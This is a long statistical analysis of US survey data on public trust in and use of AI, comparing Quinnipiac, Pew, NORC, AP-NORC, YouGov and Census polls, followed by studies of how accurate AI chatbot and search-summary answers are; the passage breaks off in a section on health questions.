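The AI alone would miss 1 in 20 tumors. Adding the radiologist, who is less accurate, would cut that number by 90%. The reduction could be smaller because the same faint tumor may be hard for both to see. If the radiologist misses every tumor that the AI misses, the second reading won't find any more tumors.

Two readers can also raise more false alarms. If the AI wrongly flags 5 healthy scans in 100, the radiologist wrongly flags 10, and doctors follow up on either warning, then 14.5 healthy patients in 100 will get further tests (1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145). And if the radiologist can overrule the AI, the combination may be less accurate than the AI alone. Quinnipiac didn't describe how the combination would work, so respondents could imagine the best version. It also mentioned no extra cost or delay, and put "solely" in both other answers, which makes them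 sound rash.

The 81% is therefore weak evidence of distrust. It could even count as acceptance, since 84% of adults wanted AI to have some part in reading their scans.

The 14% are better evidence for O'Neill. Among people who wanted a single reader, more than four times as many chose the human as chose the AI, although they had been told in the question that the AI was more accurate. Some may not have believed this. Others may have wanted a person who could explain the result or answer for a mistake, which is a different concern from accuracy.

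Group differences also suggest that distrust of AI is linked to wanting only a human to read one's scans. In households with incomes under $50,000, 36% said they could hardly ever trust AI's information, 20% wanted only a human to read their scans, and 72% wanted both a human and AI. In the three higher income groups, 17% to 23% could hardly ever trust it, 8% to 10% wanted only a human, and 85% to 89% wanted both. Graduates were also less distrustful than other adults and more likely to want both (87% against 78%). The pattern doesn't hold for gender, since women were more likely than men to want only a human (17% against 10%) even though 27% of each said they could hardly ever trust AI.

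A fairer test of O'Neill's interpretation would be to ask some respondents about two human radiologists, one proven more accurate. If about 81% wanted both, that preference would have little to do with AI.

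## How many people use AI and distrust it

About half of adults had used AI for research and about three-quarters had low trust in its information, but many of those with low trust may never have used a chatbot. A crosstab of trust by use would show how many people were in both groups, but the Quinnipiac University Poll didn't publish one in March 2026. The published totals still limit how large or small the overlap could be, and a crosstab from the 2025 poll narrows the range further.

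### What the totals alone can establish

Take 100 adults who match the March results exactly. Of these, 51 have used AI for research, 49 have not, and 76 have low trust. Even if all 49 of those who haven't used it for research have low trust, the other 27 low-trust people must be among the 51 who have:

51 + 76 − 100 = 27

Between 27% and 51% of adults had used AI for research and also had low trust in it. The share would be 51% if every research user had low trust.

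Even the lower figure is slightly more than half of the research users (27 out of 51, or 53%). But sampling error could move the 27% by about 4 points, so the poll does not quite prove that most research users had low trust.

The case is stronger for use of any kind. About 69% of adults named at least one thing they had used AI for, and 76% had low trust in it. At least 45% of adults (69 + 76 − 100) must therefore be in both groups, which is 65% of everyone who had used AI. Sampling error can't plausibly bring that share below half, so the headline figures are enough to show that most people who had used AI had low trust in it.

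In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 27% of adults said they could hardly ever trust AI, and 31% named no use of it. All of the most distrustful people could therefore have been non-users, so these percentages alone don't show that anyone used AI while thinking they could hardly ever trust it.

### Trust by frequency of use in 2025

The 2025 crosstab from the Quinnipiac University Poll allows a closer estimate, because the same release gives the size of each group of users.

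| Used AI tools (April 2025) | Share of adults | High trust in this group | Low trust in this group | Low-trust members as a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very often | 16% | 43% | 55% | 8.8% |
| Sometimes | 25% | 23% | 74% | 18.5% |
| Rarely | 26% | 21% | 77% | 20.0% |
| Never | 33% | 11% | 84% | 27.7% |

The last column multiplies each group's size by its share with low trust. The first three rows add up to 47%, so nearly half of all adults used AI and had low trust in it. Since 67% of adults used AI at least rarely, that is about 71% of users. (All four rows add up to 75%, which matches the published total for low trust.)

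By the same method, 37% of adults used AI and said they could trust it "only some of the time," while 10% used it and said "hardly ever." More than half of that 10% used AI only rarely. Most of the people who said "hardly ever" in 2025 did not use AI at all.

The groups are small enough for sampling error to matter. If people who used AI very often made up 16% of the interviews, there were about 250 of them, and the margin of error for the 55% with low trust is about 8 points. Most of this group may or may not have had low trust. They were clearly less distrustful than people who used AI sometimes, since the 19-point gap is about twice its margin of error. The 3-point gap between "sometimes" and "rarely" could easily be due to chance.

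If 71% of the people who had used AI by March 2026 had low trust in it, as the 2025 figures suggest, then about 49% of adults had both used AI and had low trust in it, not far above the minimum possible overlap of 45%. This estimate assumes that users' trust did not change and that people who "have used" AI resemble those who said in 2025 that they use it.

In 2026, about 35% of adults may have used AI for research while having low trust in it. In 2025, 74% of those who used AI very often had used it for research, as had 56% of those who used it sometimes and 46% of those who used it rarely. If research users trusted AI as much as other people who used it equally often, about 69% of them had low trust. The estimate applies that share to the 51% of adults who had used AI for research in 2026. It would be lower if people who look things up with AI trust its information more than people who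 only make pictures with it, which seems quite possible.

### The overlap depends on the wording

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) also breaks down trust by how often people use AI. NORC, a survey research organization, asked 1,090 adults in November 2025 how much they trusted the information provided by AI. 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives trusted it "some" or "a lot", compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it.

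Trust rises with use here too, but most users come out as trusting. Weighting the groups by size, as with the 2025 Quinnipiac figures, only about 20% of adults used AI and had "not much" trust or none. That is less than half of Quinnipiac's 47%. (The result is approximate, because NORC's figures for occasional users add up to 103%.)

A person with moderate trust in AI could choose "some trust" in the NORC survey, the second-highest of its four answers, and "only some of the time" in the Quinnipiac poll, the second-lowest. The same opinion would count as trust in one survey and as low trust in the other, so any figure for the overlap between AI use and distrust needs to be reported with the answers it is based on. "Nearly half of adults use AI but don't trust it" overstates the distrust, because most of those people said they could trust it some of the time.

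Frequent users can also think AI is bad for information in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey from June and July in which 49% of heavy users (those who had used AI "many times" or "almost every day") expected AI to harm the accuracy of news and information online, compared with 57% of people who had not used it in the past month. The difference is within the margin of error. The question doesn't measure trust in a chatbot's answers, since someone could find those answers useful and still expect AI to fill the web with fake stories.

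### Why more users need not mean more trust

Since users trusted AI more than non-users did, the spread of AI use could have raised trust overall, but only by very little.

In the 2025 Quinnipiac crosstab, 27% of all users had high trust, compared with 11% of people who never used AI. The share of users then grew by about 6 points, taking the fall in "never used" at face value. If each new user had become as trusting as the average user, high trust among all adults would have risen by:

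0.06 × (27 − 11) = about 1 point

The poll could not have detected the effect of growing AI use on high trust, because the margin of error for the change in high trust is 3.8 points. The share of people who use AI would have had to grow by about 25 points in a year to raise high trust by even 4 points.

People who already used AI may also have started using it more often. Quinnipiac did not ask about frequency in March 2026, but NORC found that daily personal use rose by about 6 points between April and November 2025. If 6% of adults had moved from using AI sometimes or rarely to using it very often, and had become as trusting as existing very frequent users, high trust would have risen by a little over 1 more point. The two effects together would still be too small to detect.

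These calculations assume that using AI changes people's minds, but the crosstabs can't show that it does. People may instead start using AI because they already trust it, in which case their opinions were already counted and the total doesn't change. NORC suggests that "trust and use reinforce one another," which is plausible, but a single survey can show only that they are correlated.

There is direct evidence that distrust keeps some people from using chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, a month before Quinnipiac's. About half (51%) did not use chatbots. Of these non-users, 45% said a major reason was that they didn't trust chatbots to give accurate information, and another 30% called it a minor reason. Those who called it a major reason made up about 23% of all adults.

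Non-users may misjudge why they avoid AI, and more of them cited lack of interest as a major reason (60%) than cited distrust. But if even some of those who cited distrust are right about their reasons, part of the trust gap between users and non-users existed before anyone used AI. The effect of use on trust would then be smaller than it appears in the crosstab, and the expected rise in high trust would be less than 1 point.

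The flat level of trust is therefore weak evidence about how people's trust changes when they start using AI. Trust could have stayed flat even if using AI makes people somewhat more trusting, or because using it has no effect.

### Generation, income and education

The March 2026 release reports both AI use and trust by group, but not by individual. The last column of this table uses the earlier calculation to give the smallest possible share of each group that both used AI for research and had low trust in it.

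| Group (March 2026) | Used AI for research | High trust | Low trust | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 63% | 26% | 72% | 35% |
| Millennials | 52% | 25% | 73% | 25% |
| Gen X | 57% | 21% | 77% | 34% |
| Baby Boomers | 41% | 15% | 81% | 22% |
| Silent Generation | 18% | 6% | 90% | 8% |
| Income under $50,000 | 42% | 18% | 77% | 19% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 54% | 25% | 73% | 27% |
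| $100,000 to $200,000 | 53% | 14% | 83% | 36% |
| Over $200,000 | 72% | 32% | 68% | 40% |
| College graduates | 60% | 22% | 77% | 37% |
| No college degree | 46% | 19% | 76% | 22% |

Younger generations generally used AI more and trusted it more. Respondents from the richest households had the highest use and the highest trust in the table. Still, at least 40% of them must have both used AI for research and had low trust in it, the largest minimum of any group, because so many had used it for research. The Silent Generation trusted AI least but had the smallest minimum, because few of its members had used AI for research.

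However, groups that use AI at similar rates don't always trust it equally. Households earning $100,000 to $200,000 used AI for research about as much as those earning $50,000 to $100,000, but had clearly lower trust. This difference may be due to chance in the sample, since the share with high trust was nearly the same across the three lower income groups in 2025 (19% to 21%). Only the richest group stood out in both years, with 38% having high trust in 2025. Men and women had used AI for research at about the same rate (53% and 49%), but 24% of men had high trust, compared with 17% of women.

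In the Quinnipiac poll, graduates were 14 percentage points more likely than other adults to have used AI for research, but only 3 points more likely to have high trust in it. NORC found that trust rose steeply with education, from 41% of people with a high school education or less to 61% of those with a bachelor's degree. The two polls mostly agree if "only some of the time" counts as trust, because 80% of graduates and 63% of other adults in the Quinnipiac poll trust AI at least some of the time.

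The Quinnipiac University Poll provides margins of error for subgroups on request. If it interviewed 250 people from each generation, the margin of error for the difference in high trust between Gen Z and Baby Boomers would be about 9 points. The 11-point gap is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Why group patterns do not prove individual ones

The generational figures in the table are consistent with people coming to trust AI by using it, but they fit the opposite pattern just as well. In Gen Z, 63% had used AI for research and 26% had high trust in it. If everyone with high trust had used AI for research, then 41% of Gen Z's research users had high trust. But everyone with high trust could instead have been among the 37% who had not used it for research, in which case none of the research users had high trust. Likewise, the 15% of Baby Boomers with high trust could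 all have been among the 59% who had not used AI for research.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring individual behavior from group totals. Here, young people could use AI more because teachers and employers expect them to, and trust it more for an unrelated reason.

The 2025 crosstab avoids this problem because it compares the answers of individual people, but it can't separate the effect of use from that of age. In that poll, 26% of Gen Z used AI tools very often, compared with 8% of Baby Boomers, so the heaviest users were younger than average. A table of trust by use within each generation would show whether heavy users trust AI more than other people their own age.

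Gen Z's use of AI for research rose the most of any generation, but the share of Gen Z with high trust in AI fell from 30% to 26%. That share also fell slightly among Millennials, Gen X and the Silent Generation, and rose slightly among Baby Boomers. All of these changes in trust are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that Gen Z's trust rose along with its use.

### People who say they know a great deal about AI

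High trust fell 14 points among people who said they knew "a great deal" about AI, the largest change in trust. The share of them who said they could hardly ever trust AI's information rose from 13% to 25%, while the share who said they could trust it "only some of the time" stayed at 46%.

In 2025, trust rose steadily with self-rated knowledge. High trust was 7% among people who said they knew "hardly anything" about AI, 16% among those who said "just some," 28% among those who said "a good amount" and 39% among those who said "a great deal." A year later the figures were 12%, 19%, 26% and 25%. If the change is real, the people who feel best informed about AI no longer stand out for trusting it.

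The evidence for that is thin, because the drop only just exceeds its margin of error and is one of 20 such comparisons that can be made from the release. Even if trust had not changed in any of the 20 groups, and the groups were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one change this large relative to its standard error.

A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% allowance for false alarms by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the margin widens from 12 points to about 18, which is larger than the drop. The correction is rather strict here because the groups overlap, so their results are not independent. Under this correction, the poll can't establish that trust fell among these people, though it may still have fallen.

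The makeup of the group claiming this much knowledge also changed. The share of adults in households earning over $200,000 who said they knew a great deal about AI fell from 29% in 2025 to 14% in 2026. Among women, the share rose from 8% to 12%, and among men it hardly changed. Since rich households are more trusting than average and women are less trusting, the group would have become somewhat less trusting even if nobody had changed their mind. This probably explains only a few of the 14 points.

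In 2025, 18% of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI also said they never used AI tools. Even a real drop in this group's trust would therefore not show that experienced users had become disillusioned.

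## What other surveys find

Other pollsters have also found that most Americans have used AI and that few strongly trust its information. But the share who trust AI's information ranges from 14% to 50% across surveys taken between June 2025 and August 2026. Most of that variation comes from differences in the questions and in who was surveyed, so a figure from one survey isn't enough to refute a figure from another.

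### What the Census Bureau's 14% measures

The lowest figure comes from an online survey by the U.S. Census Bureau. The Bureau collected the data in June 2025 from a sample of about 30,000 households, according to *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026). The file it released in April 2026 contains answers from 7,485 people.

The Bureau first asked whether the respondent or anyone else in the household had used an AI tool in the last two months, and for what. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 57% reported some use and 35% reported using AI to find information. (Other analyses of the same file differ by about a point, probably because of how they treat people who left the question blank.)

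The survey put the trust question only to people who reported some household AI use. According to the Atlanta Regional Commission (2026), a planning agency that analyzed the data, these people chose the statements they agreed with from a list about AI. About 14% agreed that they trusted information from AI systems.

The 14% is therefore a share of adults in households that had recently used AI. As a share of all adults, it is:

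0.57 × 0.14 = 0.08, or 8%

The other 43% of adults never saw the statement. USAFacts states the base correctly in the body of its article, but wrongly says in its summary line that "14% of people trust that information."

The other 86% do not necessarily distrust AI. People usually mark fewer statements on a list than they would agree with if they had to answer yes or no to each one, so someone with moderate trust could easily leave this one blank. Even the statement that AI made them more productive got only 42%. Some respondents may never have used AI themselves, since a spouse's or child's use was enough to qualify them.

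In Quinnipiac's poll two months earlier, 27% of AI users had high trust in the information AI provides, about twice the Census share. Much of that difference is probably due to the checklist.

### How many people use AI

A question about households counts people who merely live with a user. Suppose every respondent lived with one other person, and the two decided independently whether to use AI. Then 57% of households would report some use even if only 34% of individuals used it:

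1 − (1 − 0.344)² = 0.57

The individual figure was probably well above 34%, because many people live alone and people who live together tend to have similar habits. But it can't have been higher than the household figure.

The Census question also covered only a two-month period and defined AI broadly. Its full wording, given by the Atlanta Regional Commission, lists virtual assistants and online translation tools as examples alongside ChatGPT. The time limit lowers the result and the broad definition raises it, so the 35% who used AI to find information is hard to compare with Quinnipiac's 37% from April 2025.

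Surveys from early 2026 are easier to compare with the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), in which 51% had used AI for research. In an April survey by the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026), 74% of respondents had used AI in the past 12 months, and 60% of those users, or about 44% of all respondents, had used it for research or gathering information. Echelon listed getting answers to objective questions as a separate use, so people who had only looked up facts may not have counted that as research.

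In Pew's February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots and about 40% used them to search for information. Pew asked whether people "ever use" a chatbot, which leaves out those who tried one and stopped, and the question didn't cover other kinds of AI. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure. Someone who reads these summaries but never uses a chatbot would answer no to Pew's chatbot question but could have answered yes to Quinnipiac's.

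Echelon and Pew found nearly the same use of ChatGPT (46% and 44%), but 42% of Echelon's respondents had used Google Gemini, compared with 24% of Pew's. Some of Echelon's respondents may have counted the AI summaries in Google's search results as Gemini.

Quinnipiac and NORC interviewed people in the same week of April 2025. In the NORC survey, 51% said they never used AI for personal activities, while 33% in Quinnipiac's poll said they never used AI tools. NORC asked about the workplace separately, so its 51% would include anyone who used AI only at work. Quinnipiac also named three chatbots, which may have helped people remember using them. The 18-point gap between the surveys is larger than the rise in research use that Quinnipiac found over the following year.

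Three surveys from February and March 2026 asked about AI at work, and their results range from 32% to 55%. The highest figure is from a later round of the Census survey. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, but 30% of these people hadn't used it at all in the past week. The share of workers who had used it in the past week was therefore:

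0.55 × 0.70 = 0.385, or about 38%

Pew found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, and Quinnipiac found that 32% were currently using AI to help them do their jobs. Most of the apparent disagreement disappears when the Census figure counts only recent use.

People use AI much less for news than for other information. Pew found that 13% of adults got news from chatbots. In May 2026 Gallup found that 7% relied on AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" for news and 57% didn't use them for news at all (Semafor, *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds*, 2026). The remaining third, roughly, used AI for news a little, and many of them might have answered no to a yes-or-no question like Pew's. The 51% in Quinnipiac's poll therefore doesn't show that half of Americans follow the news through AI.

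### How many people trust its information

When NORC asked adults in November 2025 how much they trusted the information provided by AI, 5% said a lot, 45% some, 31% not much and 19% not at all. Half were on the trusting side of the scale, compared with 21% in Quinnipiac's poll four months later.

A later survey suggests that the difference comes mostly from the questions. AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC, interviewed 1,036 adults between July 29 and August 10, 2026, for *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). USAFacts paid for the survey. AP-NORC asked how confident people were that information from AI chatbots or search results is "reliable and factual." Of all adults, 9% were extremely or very confident, 41% were somewhat confident, and 49% were not very or not at all confident. This is close to NORC's even split.

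But AP-NORC also asked the same people how often they thought the results of AI chat programs were based on factual information. Only 16% said always or often, while 43% said sometimes and 41% said rarely or never. Quinnipiac's 76% counts "only some of the time" as a low answer. Counting "sometimes" the same way would put the AP-NORC figure at 84%.

At least a third of adults must have been somewhat confident or more in AI's information and also have said that chatbots' results are factual no more than sometimes:

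50 + 84 − 100 = 34

Many people who say they have some confidence in AI also give low answers when asked how often it is right. This supports a mild interpretation of "only some of the time."

AI's 16% was close to the 18% who said that media reporting was always or often based on facts, and higher than the 10% who said so of policymakers' decisions. The low trust in AI may therefore partly reflect a low opinion of public information in general. But when the question was narrowed to information about the government, chatbots were the least trusted of 15 sources, below social media and businesses, and 71% trusted them only a little or not at all.

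YouGov's results fall between Quinnipiac's and NORC's. In a February 13–16, 2026 poll for The Economist that asked about AI in general, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted it at least a fair amount, while 58% trusted it not much or not at all. An undated YouGov report found that 5% trusted AI's recommendations and information "a lot" and 26% "somewhat." Their 31% total is well below NORC's 50% even though the answer options are similar, so wording doesn't fully explain the difference between the polls.

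The Pew Research Center has published no figure for how many adults trust AI's answers. The questionnaire in its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) mentions distrust of chatbots' accuracy only as a reason for not using them, although Pew held some questions back. The closest question for users was whether chatbots help or hurt how informed they are. About three in ten adults said chatbots help and 5% said they hurt. The question went only to users, who are half of adults, so most users apparently think chatbots leave them better informed.

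| Survey | Dates | Sample and method | Use | Trust in information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAFacts (Census data) | June 16–25, 2025 | 7,485 adults, online | 57% of adults reported household use in the last two months; 35% to find information | 14% of those reporting household use agreed that they trust it |
| NORC | November 7–9, 2025 | 1,090 adults, survey panel | 62% use AI in personal life | 50% some or a lot; 50% not much or none |
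| YouGov | February 13–16, 2026 | Adults, online | 63% have used AI; 23% use it regularly | 35% at least a fair amount; 58% not much or none (AI in general) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 adults, mostly online | 49% use chatbots; about 40% to search for information | No figure for all adults |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 adults, phone | 51% have used AI for research; 27% never used AI | 21% high; 76% low |
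| Echelon Insights | April 2026 | About 2,080 people | 74% used AI in the past 12 months; about 44% for research | No figure |
| AP-NORC | July 29–August 10, 2026 | 1,036 adults, nearly all online | 11% get information about the government from chatbots daily | 50% at least somewhat confident; 49% not confident |

### Phone and online interviews

Quinnipiac's is the only phone poll in the table. The best available check on whether interviewing by phone made a difference is to compare it with Pew's online survey, which took place a month apart from it and asked about some of the same uses. In both, 20% of adults used AI for medical advice, and 5% in Quinnipiac's poll and about 4% in Pew's used it for companionship. Pew's narrower wording should have made its figures somewhat lower, so interviewing online may have raised them slightly, but a large effect is unlikely.

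Trust is harder to check because no one has asked the same question about AI both by phone and online. People on the phone tend to favor the last answers they hear, while people reading a screen tend to favor the first. If Quinnipiac's interviewers read the trust answers in the order the release lists them, "hardly ever" came last, and its 27% may be slightly too high. Pew reduces this effect on many questions by reversing the order for some respondents. Still, phone and online results were nearly identical when Pew tested its similar question about trust in government, so interviewing by phone probably explains little of the gap between Quinnipiac's 21% and NORC's 50%.

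To avoid missing people who are rarely online, Pew interviews some people by phone and weights its sample by how often people use the internet. Internet use is more closely related to AI use than anything Quinnipiac weights by. But only 3% of the people Pew originally tried to recruit took the February survey, after refusals and dropouts at each stage. AP-NORC had a response rate of about 10%. All of these surveys rely heavily on weighting, whether people answer by phone or online.

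### Use is rising everywhere

Pew, NORC, AP-NORC and KFF have each repeated a question about AI use, and all of them found increases.

In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who used chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Gottfried and colleagues note that the question changed from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. The new wording leaves out people who have stopped, so the true increase may have been more than 16 points. Pew also began putting the question to people who had heard nothing about chatbots, but few of them are likely to have been users.

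Pew found that the share of people who reported using ChatGPT rose from 34% in February and March 2025 to 44% in February 2026, almost the same period as Quinnipiac's two polls and with a similar change in question wording. This is good independent support for Quinnipiac's finding that AI use grew substantially that year, although Pew asked about using ChatGPT for anything and Quinnipiac asked about using any AI tool for research.

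NORC found that the share of people who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Most of the drop came before late August. KFF found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly in 2026, up from 17% in June 2024 (Becker's, *29% of US adults use AI for health information monthly*, 2026). According to AP-NORC, use of chatbots for news rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026.

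### The evidence on trust is mixed

Quinnipiac found no change in trust between April 2025 and March 2026. AP-NORC, which has asked its question about confidence three times, found a clear improvement over a longer period.

| Confidence that AI information is reliable and factual | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very confident | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Somewhat confident | 33% | 30% | 41% |
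| Not very or not at all confident | 61% | 64% | 49% |

The share without confidence fell by 15 points between the summers of 2024 and 2026. AP-NORC's margin of error in 2026 was 4.1 points. If it was about the same in 2024, the margin for the change is about 5.8 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the drop.

If confidence had risen steadily over those two years, the share of people without it would have fallen by about 7 points in the 11 months between Quinnipiac's polls. Quinnipiac's results rule out a drop in low trust of more than about 3 points over that time. Either the two questions measure different things or most of the change happened outside those 11 months.

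The surveys asked different questions, so a person who went from "not very confident" to "somewhat confident" might have told Quinnipiac "only some of the time" both times. But if many people had gained confidence in this way, some of them should have stopped answering "hardly ever," and the share giving that answer rose by 3 points (within the margin of error).

Timing is at least as likely an explanation. AP-NORC's surveys are consistent with trust rising either before April 2025, when Quinnipiac first asked its question, or after March 2026. NORC found an even split in November 2025, similar to AP-NORC's in August 2026. This hints that trust rose before April 2025, but the evidence is weak because the two organizations worded their questions differently.

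YouGov describes trust in AI as "low and declining." The Census Bureau and NORC have each published only one measurement of trust, so their data can't show a trend. Quinnipiac's finding that trust was flat is sound for the year it covers, but it doesn't show whether Americans' trust in AI has improved since chatbots became popular.

### General opinions of AI

As in Quinnipiac's polls, higher trust in AI's information has not come with more favorable opinions of its effects. Confidence in AI's information was higher in 2026 than in 2024, but AP-NORC also found that the share of adults expecting AI to do more to hurt than to help society rose from 44% in September 2025 to 52% in the summer of 2026. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%), while in Quinnipiac's March poll, Gen Z had the highest trust in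 AI's information of any generation.

The Bentley-Gallup survey, which Gallup runs with Bentley University, also found that Americans, especially young adults, became more skeptical about AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs after two years of improving attitudes (Gallup, 2026). In November 2025, NORC found that 54% of adults expected AI to make society worse over the next 20 years and 37% expected it to make society better, even though half had at least some trust in information from AI.

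Quinnipiac's latest survey on AI, released on September 30, 2026, suggests that opinion has stopped getting worse, at least for now. In it, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, nearly the same as in March. The survey also found that 73% of adults were concerned about AI's possible threat to human survival and 86% supported safety standards for AI companies.

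### Trust in AI companies and their leaders

In the September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29% said "not so much" and 45% said "none at all"). That is close to the 76% with low trust in AI's information, but the two figures come from different questions and don't form a trend.

NORC's question about information offered almost the same four answer choices as Quinnipiac's question about leaders. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% of adults had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders, compared with 50% who told NORC they trusted AI's information that much. The surveys were ten months apart and used different methods, but a 26-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Many people apparently trust what a chatbot tells them to some extent but distrust the executives who sell it.

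In February 2026, Pew also found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. In AP-NORC's polling, however, confidence in the information AI provides rose over roughly the same period.

Democrats and Republicans also differ more in their confidence in AI companies than in their trust in AI's information. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in AI companies, although the parties had barely differed two years earlier. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the parties were within a point of each other in their trust in AI's information.

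## Whether low trust fits the accuracy of AI answers

Low trust in AI's information is a mistake only if the information is more reliable than people think. In tests from 2025 and 2026, between 9% and 81% of AI answers had something wrong, depending on the questions and on what testers counted as wrong. On short factual questions, Google's AI search summaries now get about nine in ten right. That is much better than "only some of the time," if people meant the phrase literally.

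### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the information is correct. Someone who expects nine answers in ten to be right has calibrated trust in a tool that gets nine in ten right, and too much trust in one that gets six in ten right.

A tool that gets 90 answers in 100 right is right "most of the time," but a user who can't tell which ten are wrong has reason to doubt each one. The risk grows when a task depends on several answers. If the errors are independent, the chance that five answers are all right is:

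0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Someone who plans a trip around five answers therefore has a 41% chance of relying on at least one error.

Now suppose the user notices something odd about six of the ten wrong answers and never doubts a right one. Setting those six aside leaves 94 answers, of which 4 (about 4%) are wrong. The tool is no more accurate, but its user has good reason to trust the remaining answers. How much trust a tool deserves depends both on how often it is wrong and on how easily people can tell when it is.

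### News and election answers

The best-known audit of AI news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions from real audiences, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists judged 2,709 answers.

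At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had some flaw. The most common significant problem was sourcing (31% of answers), such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim. Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, which is the figure to compare with people's trust in the information. Gemini raised the 45% figure considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three assistants averaged about 34%. All four had significant accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

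The assistants did worst on stories that had changed quickly. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Three of the assistants said Francis was still pope weeks after his death, and one gave the date of his death in the same answer.

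The judges knew the subject, but their employers compete with AI companies for audiences and want more control over how those companies use their work. That may have made some judges strict, especially about sourcing.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but that drop could be due to chance, since the margin of error for the change is about 7 points with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The BBC used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, so comparing the same versions might have shown more improvement.

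These figures are too old to describe current models. At the time, ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results the following July.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started something similar. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and scored the answers by hand. They called the results "mixed." Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive civic topics. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In August, Full Fact (2026)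 also reported that several models had repeated misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online.

The most recent error rate comes from a test of seven AI products on questions about how to vote in the November 2026 midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test from the consulting firm Dewey Square Group. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes an NPR report, 13.9% of the answers collected in October were wrong or outdated. In 5.9%, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

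### AI summaries in search results

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have had the most testing. At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi checked them with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions written by OpenAI. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, reports that the summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

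They also became harder to check. Among the right answers, the share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both right and fully supported therefore fell:

October 2025: 0.85 × 0.63 = 54%

February 2026: 0.91 × 0.44 = 40%

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second point seems fair, since SimpleQA's questions include when Bob Marley's home became a museum and when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Oumi also used an AI system to mark the answers, which can make mistakes.

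*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used more ordinary searches. From March 13 to April 21, 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States, and Google showed an AI summary for 13.7% of them. An AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages Google cited for it. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sample verdicts.

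The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. They did not address another 7%, contradicted 2.7%, and gave conflicting information on 1.4%. The method may explain some of the 11% without support, because the researchers could not read social media posts and because weather pages had changed by the time they were checked. If the posts did support every unsupported claim in the summaries that cited social media, the 11% would fall to about 5%.

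Xu and colleagues tested whether the summaries matched their sources, not whether the summaries were true. A summary can accurately repeat an error from a cited page, and a claim missing from the cited pages can still be correct.

### Health and money

For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google between September 16 and 18, 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians list what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. GPT-4.1 graded Google's summaries against these lists.

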